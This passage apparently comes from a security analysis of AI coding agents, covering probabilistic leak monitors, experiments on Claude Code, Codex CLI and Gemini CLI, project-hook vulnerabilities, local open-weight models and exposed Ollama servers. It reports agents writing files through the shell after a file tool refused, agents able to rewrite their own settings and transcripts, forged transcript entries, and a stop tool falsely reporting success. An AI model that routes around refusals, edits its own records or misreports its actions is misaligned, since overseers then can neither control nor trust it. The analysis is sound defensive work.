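FORGE's rules need a yes or no for each fact, but often only a probability is available. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45 per cent chance of being confidential and another a 25 per cent chance. A monitor that counts anything below 50 per cent as "no" will treat both as not confidential, although the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70 per cent. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) keep the probabilities and calculate the greatest risk consistent with them.

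In their example, an agent removes sensitive details from file A, combines the result with file B, and sends the combined file to an outside vendor. The monitor needs a description of what each command does to sensitive information. It also needs three probabilities: 0.9 that file A is sensitive, 0.2 that file B is sensitive, and 0.1 that the redaction tool fails. A classifier could supply the first two, and the third could come from tests of the tool.

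| Question | Worst case | If the three facts are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Is the redacted copy of A still sensitive? | min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.10 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Is the combined file sensitive? | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.09 + 0.20 − (0.09 × 0.20) = 0.272 |

In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive and B is not, so the two risks add up. If the company blocks anything with a risk of 30 per cent or more, the monitor blocks the file, but a monitor that assumed independence would allow it. That assumption can be badly wrong. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice on a file, the second run will probably miss whatever the first missed, but multiplying the failure rates would make the file look much safer.

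An exact calculation has to cover every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks facts individually and in pairs. They prove that its answer is never below the true worst case, so it may block too much but will not allow an action that the exact calculation would have blocked.

On recorded shell sessions with a 50 per cent risk limit, the method blocked every action above the limit and none below it. A simulation that assumed independence and a monitor that rounded each probability to yes or no each caught only 70 per cent of the actions above the limit. The method took about 0.2 seconds on average. However, the researchers generated the probabilities at random and treated the exact worst-case calculation as the right answer. The scores therefore show that the approximation is accurate,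 but give little indication of how many real leaks it would prevent.

The method also assumes that an attacker cannot make the classifier or the redaction tool fail more often, which is doubtful if the attacker wrote the file being processed. On long tasks that combine many files, the calculated risk can drift towards 100 per cent even when each starting probability is small, and the monitor would then block almost everything. Somebody also has to describe beforehand how each command affects sensitive information. This is easy for a command that copies a file, but coding agents write new scripts as they work, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues say that nobody can model those in advance. They suggest that the monitor could ask the user for approval when a calculation is too large to finish in time, but acknowledge that this risks approval fatigue.

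## Local agents that call a hosted model

The second premise of the argument about endpoints is that a developer can route every action of a hosted agent through a check. Anthropic can do this on claude.ai, for example. The model, the harness and the container where Claude's code runs are all on the company's own infrastructure, so Anthropic can log each command, limit the container's network traffic, or shut the container down while a command is running. Anthropic says most of the security work before launch was conventional, such as configuring networks and authenticating internal services to each other. This work was meant to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and keep customers' sessions apart.

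Owning the machines does not guarantee that the isolation works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 evaluation on OpenAI's infrastructure in which roughly 1,200 agents "meant to be isolated from one another" communicated with each other. The premise is still true because it concerns what a developer can do, and a developer that finds an open path on its own servers can close it for every user at once without asking them to install anything.

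### What the model provider receives

Suppose the harness runs on the programmer's laptop and only the model stays on the provider's servers. To get each reply, the harness still sends the provider the programmer's instructions, the model's earlier replies and the text each tool returned. The model also generates the next tool call on the provider's servers, so the provider can examine it before the laptop receives it. If the provider objects, it can withhold the reply or close the account.

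The provider receives text, but the effects take place on the laptop. If the model asks to run the tests, the provider receives the command and the printed output, but not a list of the files the tests opened or the connections they made. It can't check the output against the state of the laptop, so it depends on the harness to report accurately. Some effects involve no further request to the model. If the agent writes a script and schedules it to run every night, the provider can't stop the script by closing the account.

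The programmer can also replace the harness with a modified one that omits the approval prompts but still sends the provider ordinary requests. As with Cowork, the provider's servers may be unable to tell the difference. A user can also keep the harness and change the model. In one set of experiments, researchers ran Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI with an OpenAI model, through a relay that was the container's only outside connection, so Anthropic and Google would have received none of those conversations.

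### A comparison with operating systems

Because the provider cannot observe effects, most of the checking has to happen in the harness or in the laptop's operating system. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined how much checking happens there for three command-line coding agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The title refers to the privilege levels, or rings, that processors offer to programs, with the kernel at ring 0. The term is metaphorical because a coding agent normally has only its user's permissions. Li and colleagues mean that the agent has no lower privilege level for untrusted material, so an action prompted by a stranger's web page has the same authority as one the user requested.

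The study took 116 operating system mechanisms, such as file permissions, memory limits and signed software packages, from standard textbooks. It searched product documentation, source code and published research for each mechanism's counterpart in agents, and used Anderson's three requirements to decide whether that counterpart was actually enforced.

| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---:|
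| Isomorphic | The agent has an equivalent that works in essentially the same way | 11 |
| Degraded | The agent has a version of it, but the safeguard fails if the model does not cooperate or if an action takes another path | 26 |
| Mutated | The function exists but behaves differently, as when resuming a session restores its text but not its running programs | 14 |
| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | 65 |

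Nine of the 116 also have a label for features with no precedent in operating systems. Tokens are one example, because they are both a computing resource and a bill. Of the 11 equivalents, only four are protections: hooks, separate memory for each program, virtual machines and sandboxes. All four work at the boundary between the agent and its host, and none separates one part of the agent from another.

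It is easy to read too much into the figure of 65. A text editor would also lack most of these mechanisms, which is acceptable because the operating system underneath supplies them. Li and colleagues reply that an agent does an operating system's work because it divides the machine's resources among several activities, controls access to them through tool calls, and keeps information between sessions. That is a good reason to expect some of the same protections, especially a record that the agent cannot rewrite. But a missing debugger is counted the same as a missing privilege boundary, and 84 of the 116 verdicts rest only on the researchers' reading of documentation and designs.

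### The experiments and the permission modes

Thirteen experiments tested 25 of the 116 mechanisms. The results agreed with the earlier verdict for 16, made it more precise for 7, and changed it from missing to degraded for 2. The 25 are not a random sample, because the researchers chose mechanisms that documentation could not settle.

Each run took place in a new container with no person present. In the scripted runs, a program replaced the model and issued fixed tool calls to test whether the harness blocks an action regardless of what a model would choose. In the real-model runs, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol chose the actions, and the researchers repeated each combination of agent and setting five times. They judged the results by inspecting the container because tool output was unreliable; for example, one tool printed "deleted" after the harness had refused the command.

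Five runs leave a lot of uncertainty. If something happens in all *n* runs, the lower end of the 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard estimate for small samples, is *n* / (*n* + 1.96²), or 57 per cent for five runs. By the same method, something that never happened in five runs could still have a true rate of up to 43 per cent. The experiments also used one version of each product and a single model. They can locate a boundary fairly well, but they do not measure how often attacks succeed or show which product is safest.

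Many results depend on the permission mode. The researchers tested each product's default mode, an edits mode that accepts file changes more readily, and a bypass mode that turns off the usual approvals. In the default and edits modes, Codex CLI's kernel sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt both stopped writes outside the project's workspace. Nobody was there to answer prompts, however, so the tests could not show how often a tired user would approve a bad request. Users who choose bypass mode have chosen to remove protection, so results from that mode shouldn't count as failures of the default settings.

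### Checks that belong to one tool

Anderson required the mechanism always to be invoked. In the scripted runs, each check applied to a particular tool, and another tool could reach the same resource without it:

| Check | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool refuses a write outside the workspace, in bypass mode | No | No | Yes |
| Shell refuses the same write, in bypass mode | No | No | No |
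| Web tool checks for internal network addresses | Yes | Has no web tool | Yes |
| Shell checks for internal network addresses | No | No | No |

Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the workspace even in bypass mode, so a user who tested only that tool might conclude that the agent could not leave the workspace. But in all five real-model runs, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Nobody had instructed the model to defeat a control, but it had a task to finish and the shell could write the file.

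The results for internal network addresses depended more on the model's choices. Codex CLI's agent reached the internal machine in five of five runs and Gemini CLI's in one of five, while Claude Code's never tried. All three used the same model, so the difference probably comes from the instructions and tools each harness supplies, but Li and colleagues did not test these separately. Claude Code's shell would have allowed the connection, so its result is evidence of how the model tends to behave with that harness, not of a barrier.

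A program can also read settings, including secret keys, that another program belonging to the same user holds in memory, and none of the three harnesses prevented this. When the researchers asked the agents to read such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it every time, and Claude Code's did so in four out of five runs. Gemini CLI's agent always masked it, but this was again due to the model's behavior, not a restriction in the harness.

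Agents can start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. Restrictions on the parent therefore also applied to its sub-agents, but the harness did not reduce a sub-agent's authority to fit a smaller job. Claude Code's tool for stopping a task reported success while the program kept running, Codex CLI's stopped the right program, and Gemini CLI had no such tool. Khan found a similar gap between reported and actual cancellation in agent frameworks.

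A missing check doesn't always lead to damage. Only Claude Code's own file-writing tool refused to overwrite a change someone else had made since the agent last read the file. Even so, the agents kept the other person's change in all 99 valid real-model runs that tested this, usually because the model reread the file or added to the end of it. These runs used gpt-6.1-sol, and a different model might overwrite the change.

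### Settings and records that the agent can write

Anderson's second concern, tampering, arises here because the harness keeps its settings and records in ordinary files under the user's account. In bypass mode, all three agents could write to their own settings, and Gemini CLI's agent could also do so in edits mode. Each result held in all five runs. The experiment did not show whether the harness would act on the changed settings.

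The transcript, the harness's record of the session, has the same weakness. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite theirs. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt, but only because a filter for a certain type of command happened to catch it. Anyone who reads the transcript to find out what an agent did may be relying on a file the agent could have edited.

When a user resumes a saved session, the harness loads its transcript into the model's input without checking who wrote it. The researchers added a false record in the correct format, and all three products presented it to the model as a message from the user in all eight runs per product. The provider would therefore receive an instruction that the user never gave, with nothing in the text to mark it as false. The products did not carry over the old session's permission mode, which limits what a false message could achieve.

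Notes that an agent saves also become instructions in later sessions. A note in the user's general settings folder loaded in every project, and deleting the note left a copy in the transcript. A false date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, because the agents checked the computer's clock. But they accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs, which matters if a rule forbids some action until a certain date.

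The harness also has to identify who sent each message, as Saltzer and Schroeder's guard did. When a sub-agent finishes, the harness passes its report to the parent with a label naming the sender. Claude Code and Gemini CLI formatted the report so that a false label inside it could not pass for the real one. In Codex CLI, a false label looked identical to the real one. The researchers did not test whether a false label changes the parent's behaviour.

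Li and colleagues informed the companies but decided that none of these weaknesses was an exploit, since each requires write access to the user's files. That standard is reasonable for an outside attacker, who would need to break in first, but it is less reassuring for a coding agent, which often has that access from the start because it runs under the programmer's account. The researchers' highest priorities include a log that the agent cannot reach and that links each action to the input that caused it.

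### AI monitors and the third requirement

Claude Code and Codex CLI can both use a model to review the agent's actions. Such a monitor has no short list of rules to verify, but the harness code around it can follow a simple rule, such as blocking the action if no valid answer arrives. Li and colleagues tested this rule in both products with five kinds of failure, including an empty reply, an error and a dropped connection. Both products blocked the action every time, after retrying for one to three minutes.

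They then gave the monitors harmless actions to judge, with gpt-6.1-sol as the reviewing model. Codex CLI's monitor approved all 30. Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it and refused one involving a test file as "irreversible local destruction". The refusal message included a note that the agent could try another tool, which is useful after a false alarm but worrying after a correct refusal. Reviewing one action used 30,000 to 180,000 input tokens in Claude Code and about 6,000 in Codex CLI.

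The researchers deliberately included no harmful actions in these tests, so the results can't be used to estimate how many a monitor would miss. Anthropic's own figure, about 17 per cent of overeager actions missed, is more informative. The experiment does show that both monitors read the text of the proposed action, which the agent wrote, and that Codex CLI's monitor also reads tool output and the agent's justification. Each monitor runs separately from the agent but depends on it for much of its evidence. Codex CLI then stores the verdict in a file that the agent can write to.

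### An audit of defences

Li and colleagues also rated published defences against Anderson's requirements. The main types come out as follows:

| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the instructions given to the model | No | No | No |
| Marks that set off untrusted text in the model's input | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions or separate them from data | Partly | No | No |
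| Hooks that intercept tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limits on which tools the agent may use | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Tracking or separating untrusted information outside the model | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Formal rules that a program outside the model enforces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox on the host | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three defences depend on how the model interprets its input, and the model may not comply. Li and colleagues conclude that these defences can make an agent more useful but cannot enforce a policy. Their reasoning is sound if the goal is Anderson's standard of assurance. The defences still have some value, because a model that usually ignores planted instructions will cause fewer accidents.

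The ratings in the lower half are generous. They cover each mechanism only on the path where it is installed, and the researchers' own experiments found other paths. Palumbo and colleagues, whose system enforces formal rules, acknowledged the same limit. A hook is tamper-proof against the agent only if the agent can't change the file that defines it, and bypass mode doesn't guarantee that. The last column shows whether someone can check the policy in advance. Anderson's requirement was stricter, because the mechanism had to be small enough to analyse completely. A sandbox that depends on an ordinary laptop kernel does not meet that requirement.

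### Commands that ran before the user agreed

Companies can enforce rules with hooks, which are commands that a harness runs at set moments. But Claude Code also accepts hooks from a project's own settings file, which any contributor can change. Opening a stranger's project in Claude Code could therefore run commands that the stranger wrote. The protection was a start-up dialog asking whether the user trusted the folder.

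*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three ways this protection failed. Donenfeld and Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, reported each flaw to Anthropic before publishing. In the first, they accepted the dialog, which said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". The project's hook then ran at once, without the separate permission request they expected and would have received for a shell command. In the second, the project's settings approved its own tool servers, and the commands ran before anyone could read the dialog. In the third, the settings redirected Claude Code's traffic to another address, and the program sent the user's access key there before the user had answered the dialog. The key could give access to files that a whole team shared on Anthropic's servers.

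Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* confirms that commands in project settings could run before the dialog appeared. Public vulnerability databases record related flaws that other researchers found. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) concerns the package manager Yarn, OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) concerns the permission mode, and NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* concerns the check for whether the user had already trusted a folder.

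| What happened without proper consent | Reported or published | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The project's hooks ran after one general question | July 2025 | A clearer warning, August 2025 |
| Tool servers started because the project had approved them itself | September 2025 | No server starts before the user approves, September 2025 |
| The access key went to an address in the project's settings | October 2025 | No requests to the model before the user agrees, December 2025 |
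| A version check on Yarn ran code from the project | November 2025 | Software update |
| Claude Code took its permission mode from the project before deciding whether to ask for trust | March 2026 | Version 2.1.53 |
| Claude Code mistook a new project for a trusted one and ran its hooks | May 2026 | Version 2.1.84 |

These are all failures of mediation at start-up. The check existed, but the harness did some work before it or relied on the project's own files to decide whether to perform it. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project and loading its settings like a request arriving from the internet. This is better than a clearer warning because it puts the check first and does not depend on the user reading carefully. The later entries in the table suggest that it is hard to list everything a harness does at start-up.

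The model provider could not have caught the hooks by examining tool calls, because the harness ran them without calling the model. Fixes also take longer to reach laptops than servers. According to NVD, users on the standard update channel received one of these fixes automatically, while users who update manually had to install it themselves.

### Agents on work computers

Evidence about how many such agents companies have comes mostly from firms that sell products to find them. Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reports that a Fortune 500 customer of the security company CrowdStrike searched its endpoints in August 2026 and found 18,000 active agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro. It had approved 300 of them. CrowdStrike announced these figures while launching the product that did the counting, and would not tell Columbus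 how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without the company's knowledge. One customer's total cannot support an estimate for companies in general, but it is strong evidence that a large company can badly underestimate the number of agents on its machines.

Few companies seem to isolate even their highest-risk agents. In a July 2026 survey of 116 enterprises by VentureBeat, the publication Columbus writes for, 18 per cent isolated these agents, and 8 per cent both isolated them and enforced their permissions.

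An administrator can get information from the provider or from the laptop. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces a test feature that lets companies on the Enterprise plan download transcripts of Claude Code sessions from Anthropic, including sessions on employees' own computers. Anthropic says a transcript contains the user's prompts, the model's replies, and the tool calls with their results. By default, Anthropic keeps transcripts of local sessions for six years, though a company can set a shorter period. An agent that can edit only the laptop's files cannot change a copy that Anthropic already holds, so these transcripts partly address Li and colleagues' objection to records that the agent writes.

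The system includes a local session only if the user was signed in with the organization's account, so it would leave out a programmer's sessions under a personal account. For companies that connect their own software to Claude through the developer platform, the same interface records events such as logins and settings changes, but Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API* says it does not log users' interactions with the model. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) adds that the transcripts do not cover local hooks, local configuration or work with other companies' models.

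Software on the laptop can fill some of these gaps. In a CrowdStrike demonstration, Claude Code installed a plugin that set up a tool server on the same machine, and the server stole credentials whenever the agent called a tool. Nobody had manipulated the model, so a monitor that read only the conversation would have found nothing wrong. CrowdStrike said that its endpoint sensor detected the theft. Because the company designed the attack itself, the demonstration is weak evidence of how often the sensor would succeed, but it is a clear example of an agent's action having an effect on the laptop that the model provider does not see.

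More visibility also means more alerts to review. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) presents a security vendor's data in which AI-related alerts rose by 685 per cent between February and June 2026. The vendor classed 94.1 per cent of them as noise and 5.8 per cent as genuine risks. An analyst who reviews this mixture every day may become as inattentive as a user who approves prompts all day.

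Andrew Obadiaru, head of information security at the testing firm Cobalt, told Columbus that a company should first find its agents and work out which permissions each one really has. The provider's transcripts can help with agents that use the company's accounts, but the company has to search the laptops to find the others.

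## Open-weight models run on the user's own hardware

Anthropic can supply transcripts of a programmer's sessions because the model runs on its servers. If the programmer instead connects the harness to an open-weight model running on their laptop, the instructions, tool calls and results stay there, and no provider has a transcript.

When an open-weight model runs on a user's laptop, the company that trained it receives none of the conversation, so it can't examine a tool call before the laptop carries it out. It can't refuse a request or suspend the user, because the user needs no account. It also can't change the model on the laptop. It may publish a safer version or delete the old one from its website, but existing copies keep working. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes these losses as permanent. The company's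 training still affects how the model behaves, although users can often remove built-in safeguards.

The controls that remain never belonged to the model's developer:

| Control | Who has it | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Whoever administers the machine | Files, programs and connections on that machine |
| Network | The owner, an employer or an internet provider | Where traffic goes, and its contents if the operator can decrypt them |
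| Services the agent calls | The companies that run them | Requests for their own data and functions |
| Supply of hardware | Chip makers, sellers and governments | Who gets advanced chips, and perhaps where the chips are |

The kernel opens a file for an agent the same way whether the agent's model runs on the laptop or in a data centre, so a check in the kernel works equally well in both cases.

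Open-weight models can also run on a hosting company's servers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights in August 2026. A company that hosts one of these models receives the conversation and can refuse service, much as the developer of a closed model can. But a user it refuses can use the same model through another host or run it on their own hardware.

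### What a home computer can run

The best open-weight models are roughly three to eight months behind the best hosted ones, depending on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. By this measure, the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

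The gap looks somewhat wider in cybersecurity, where misuse is a particular worry. AISI put GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the models it tested through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) bases its estimate on the newer GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind on a range of benchmarks.

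The estimates vary partly because they use different benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, intentionally or not, so the shorter estimates may understate how far open-weight models lag.

These leading models don't fit on an ordinary laptop. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a model with about a trillion parameters, roughly the size of Amazon Ergo, needs about 500 gigabytes for its weights alone. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters and needs about 13.5 gigabytes. *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) considers it capable enough for serious work with agents and says that a compressed version runs on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card from 2020 with 24 gigabytes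 of memory.

Smaller models are somewhat less capable. On the general index that Mozilla uses, the best open model for a single server scores 10 points below the top model, and the best for a single graphics processor (GPU) 23 points below. The gap could be larger on a home computer, since data-centre GPUs have much more memory than gaming cards. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs matched the performance of the best models within a year. If that still holds, a gaming computer can now run an agent about as good as the best hosted agents of late 2025.

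### An owner who wants oversight

Winkler, in *The Sandboxed Local Agent*, describes a setup for a Mac whose owner trusts neither the agent nor its developers. The model runs on a server that only the same machine can reach. The harness, an open-source coding agent called Qwen Code, runs inside nono, a sandboxing tool built on Seatbelt. The sandbox is meant to let the agent read and write only in a chosen working folder and reach the model through a local proxy. The owner can also block DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, while the agent runs. Winkler avoided containers and virtual machines because the model needed the memory.

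Winkler's tests cover these paths:

- network connections and DNS lookups
- reading and writing outside the permitted folders
- links that lead out of those folders
- access to other processes, higher privileges and escapes from the sandbox
- the clipboard, the screen and launchd, the part of macOS that starts programs in the background

This is a better list than most owners would think of. The links were a problem for Janus in the 1990s, and launchd matters because a program it starts later might run outside the sandbox. But the list can only include paths Winkler knew about. Winkler also found a current security or design problem in every tool under consideration, so the owner has to maintain the setup.

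The owner of a local agent can cut it off from the internet completely. An agent with a hosted model has to stay connected to its provider, and files left Claude Cowork through that connection. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* points out that a model's weights can't open a network connection; only the software around them can. The owner can therefore put the agent's tools on a network with no route to the internet and let them connect to the model locally.

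Running the model locally makes a blunt rule against leaks practical, such as Schneider's ban on sending anything after reading a file. If the ban covers only messages that leave the laptop, a local agent can read the whole project and fix a failing test without violating the ban. The owner can also log everything the model receives and produces, and if the machine is secure, nobody can replace the model without the owner's knowledge.

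InsiderLLM wrote its guide because agents using Qwen3.8 had tried to contact invented Alibaba Cloud addresses, for reasons nobody outside Alibaba knew. The guide's remedy works whatever the reason, but it needs testing. One setting that was supposed to cut off the network let all traffic through without warning, and another setup disrupted the connections of every other user on the machine.

Companies can use the same approach on larger machines. *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models* (McNulty and Copeland, 2026) describes a software firm that runs two open-weight models on a workstation with two GPUs. Staff can reach the models only through a private network, and agents with unrestricted permissions run only in isolated virtual machines without access to client code or data. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) describes a setup in which three agents each have their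 own gVisor sandbox and the program that runs their models is also sandboxed.

Owners who run open-weight models on their own hardware give up the provider's monitoring and usually some capability, but they can mediate paths that must stay open for a hosted agent. Their assurance comes from their own checks, so it depends on how well they test.

### An owner who leaves the server open

Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models. By default it accepts connections only from its own machine, which fits Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse access unless someone grants it. But changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it has no built-in login to keep strangers out. Contributors have proposed adding one several times. A maintainer replied in December 2024 that users could put a proxy server in front of Ollama to check who is connecting.

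LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) objects that nobody adds a proxy, and reports 12,269 exposed servers. "Nobody" is too strong, because a scan for open servers can't count the owners who did add one. Still, the number shows that many people won't build a check that the software leaves to them. Khan had the same problem with wrappers that depend on developers' discipline.

The largest study, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. They were not all open at once. The scans found 36 per cent only once, and about 23,000 persistent hosts accounted for most of the activity. A blog post, *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, counted over 25,000 in April 2026 using Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet. The same search had found 1,139 in September 2025, but Shodan got better at recognising Ollama between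 the two counts. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) reports a much higher estimate from the security company Cyera. Most of this evidence is consistent with low tens of thousands of hosts being open at any one time, and many more being open briefly.

SentinelLABS found that 48 per cent of the hosts advertised tool calling, and it considers tools without proper authentication the most serious risk. Ollama applies the tool-calling label to models that can produce tool calls. A stranger who connects receives those calls as text and needs a harness to carry them out, so the figure does not measure how many machines would run a stranger's commands. Most of the hosts run small models, commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the most common families are old ones such as Llama and Qwen2.

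Even so, a stranger can use the model for spam or phishing while the owner pays for the electricity. Sandboxing the owner's agent would not prevent this, because the stranger connects to the model directly. The flaw that Cyera reported is worse for the owner, because an attacker could read data from the server's memory by sending Ollama a specially made model file, without logging in. This is a good reason to sandbox the model server too, as Perot and Chen did.

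About a third of the hosts were on the networks of large cloud companies, which can disconnect a server. Another third were on home and telecom networks, where SentinelLABS says outsiders often have no legal or contractual power to act. SentinelLABS could not determine the network type of almost a fifth of the hosts.

### An owner who rejects oversight

An owner who wants an agent to act unchecked can turn off any monitor on the machine. Remote attestation helps only if the agent needs something from a server that requires attestation. Any technical check that this owner can't turn off therefore has to be somewhere else, such as at a service that can refuse the agent's requests.

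Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses using the best hosted models. That gap is a few months, which is not long for a hospital or a small company that is slow to install updates.

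Premise (3) of the argument about endpoints holds for open-weight models whoever the owner is, because none of these owners sends anything through the developer. But the effect of losing the developer's check depends heavily on the owner. Winkler's reader can replace it with a stricter one, the careless owner does not replace it, and the owner who rejects oversight would remove any replacement.

### Checks in chips and data centres

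Since software on the machine can't constrain an unwilling owner, some researchers have proposed building controls into the hardware or limiting access to large amounts of computing power. Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that specialised AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. The chips' owner would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips to check that the snapshots match the records and that the training followed agreed rules.

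Another proposal would have chips prove roughly where they are, mainly to detect smuggling. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Governments could also require cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, as banks identify people who open accounts.

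| Check | What it would observe | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots on training chips | Whether a large training run followed the rules | What people do with the finished model |
| Location reports | Roughly where a chip is | What the chip is computing |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Who rents a lot of computing power, and how much | Small rentals and computers that people own |

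None of these would reveal that an agent had opened the file of saved passwords. They monitor chip use, which indicates even less about what an action means than a system call does.

These checks barely apply to small models on ordinary devices. Shavit deliberately excluded consumer devices, and nobody can add a new security feature to the hardware of a graphics card sold in 2020. Running a small model also takes very little computation by the standards of these proposals. Each token requires about two operations per parameter, or 54 billion operations for Qwen3.8-27B. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 50 tokens a second, a home computer would need over a million years to perform that many.

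A limit that high would also have missed the training of many open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that eight of them, released between May 2025 and January 2026, each took between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than 6 per cent of the limit. A lower limit would require governments to examine many more training runs, and it would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

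These checks are more useful for the largest open-weight models. A model that needs 500 gigabytes of memory usually runs on a server with several data-centre GPUs, and many users will rent such a server. The cloud company then knows who the customer is and can end the rental. But a single server is a small order, and a rule aimed at huge training runs would probably not cover it.

### The case for releasing weights

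The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes part of the demand for open models to people who want "a greater control surface". Whoever runs an open model gains some control over it when the developer loses control. Despite its warnings, AISI says that open-weight models can run privately and that no provider can change or withdraw them. It also uses them in its research because some safety work requires access to the weights. Researchers can examine and test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, although reading the weights doesn't reveal everything the model will do.

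Business Standard (2026) reports a Mozilla survey in which 28 per cent of developers who chose open models cited privacy, almost as many as the 30 per cent who cited cost. McNulty and Copeland say that some of their clients forbid the use of outside AI services. Monitoring by a provider would expose data that those clients want to keep private.

Supporters also argue that openness helps defenders. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* accepts that developers can't control weights once they are released, but says that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the chips that run these models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when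 OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than organisations such as hospitals can.

Delangue's example is good evidence that a capable open model can be useful in an emergency, but it doesn't settle whether every model should be open. Most of the benefits to a careful owner come from models already available, while the added risk from a new release depends on what that model can do that earlier ones could not. The developer can test for this only while it has the sole copy, and release is the last point at which one check can cover every copy. According to The Next Web, the White House's new voluntary framework provides for cyber risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly does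 not cover open ones so far. The case for reviewing open models first is stronger, because the developer of a closed model can still correct a mistake after launch.

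## Assistants built into the operating system

An owner who runs an open-weight model still has the operating system's checks, but those checks are less reassuring when the agent comes with the operating system, because one company supplies both. Suppose the programmer asks such an assistant to collect last month's invoices and email them to an accountant. The assistant may read the screen to see what is open, click and type in the mail program, and call system interfaces that ordinary applications can't use. Each ability gives the assistant a way to reach the programmer's data, and the system's usual checks may not cover all of them.

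Anderson already wanted the operating system to be checked, because user programs could use its permissions. The services Anderson had in mind ran fixed code, whereas an assistant chooses its actions with a model whose input may include a stranger's email. If the assistant can change the access rules, or if the component that applies them relies on the assistant's decisions, then the assistant is part of the trusted computing base, and every rule on the laptop depends on a language model that nobody can analyse completely.

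### Inside the checks or beneath them

An assistant built into the operating system can run as a distinct user with its own permissions, subject to the system's access checks. When it tries to open a file, the kernel checks the request as it would any other user's. An administrator can deny it access to the mail folder, and the logs can record its actions separately from the programmer's.

An assistant can also bypass the checks by running as a system service with the right to read any window or file. The mail program may require a password, and the system may stop other applications from opening the mail folder, but the service can still read messages from the screen once the mail program displays them. In the graph, this is an edge from the screen to the assistant, which a check on the mail folder does not cover.

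In a single product, the part that clicks and types might use a limited account, while another part with much wider rights supplies the picture of the screen. Determining what an assistant can access therefore requires checking its account, the services it can call, and what those services can reach.

### The agent workspace in Windows

Windows has the best-documented example of an assistant subject to the operating system's access checks. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that looks at applications and then clicks, types and scrolls in them. It is off by default. When the user turns on the setting for experimental agents, Windows creates a separate standard account for them, without administrator rights.

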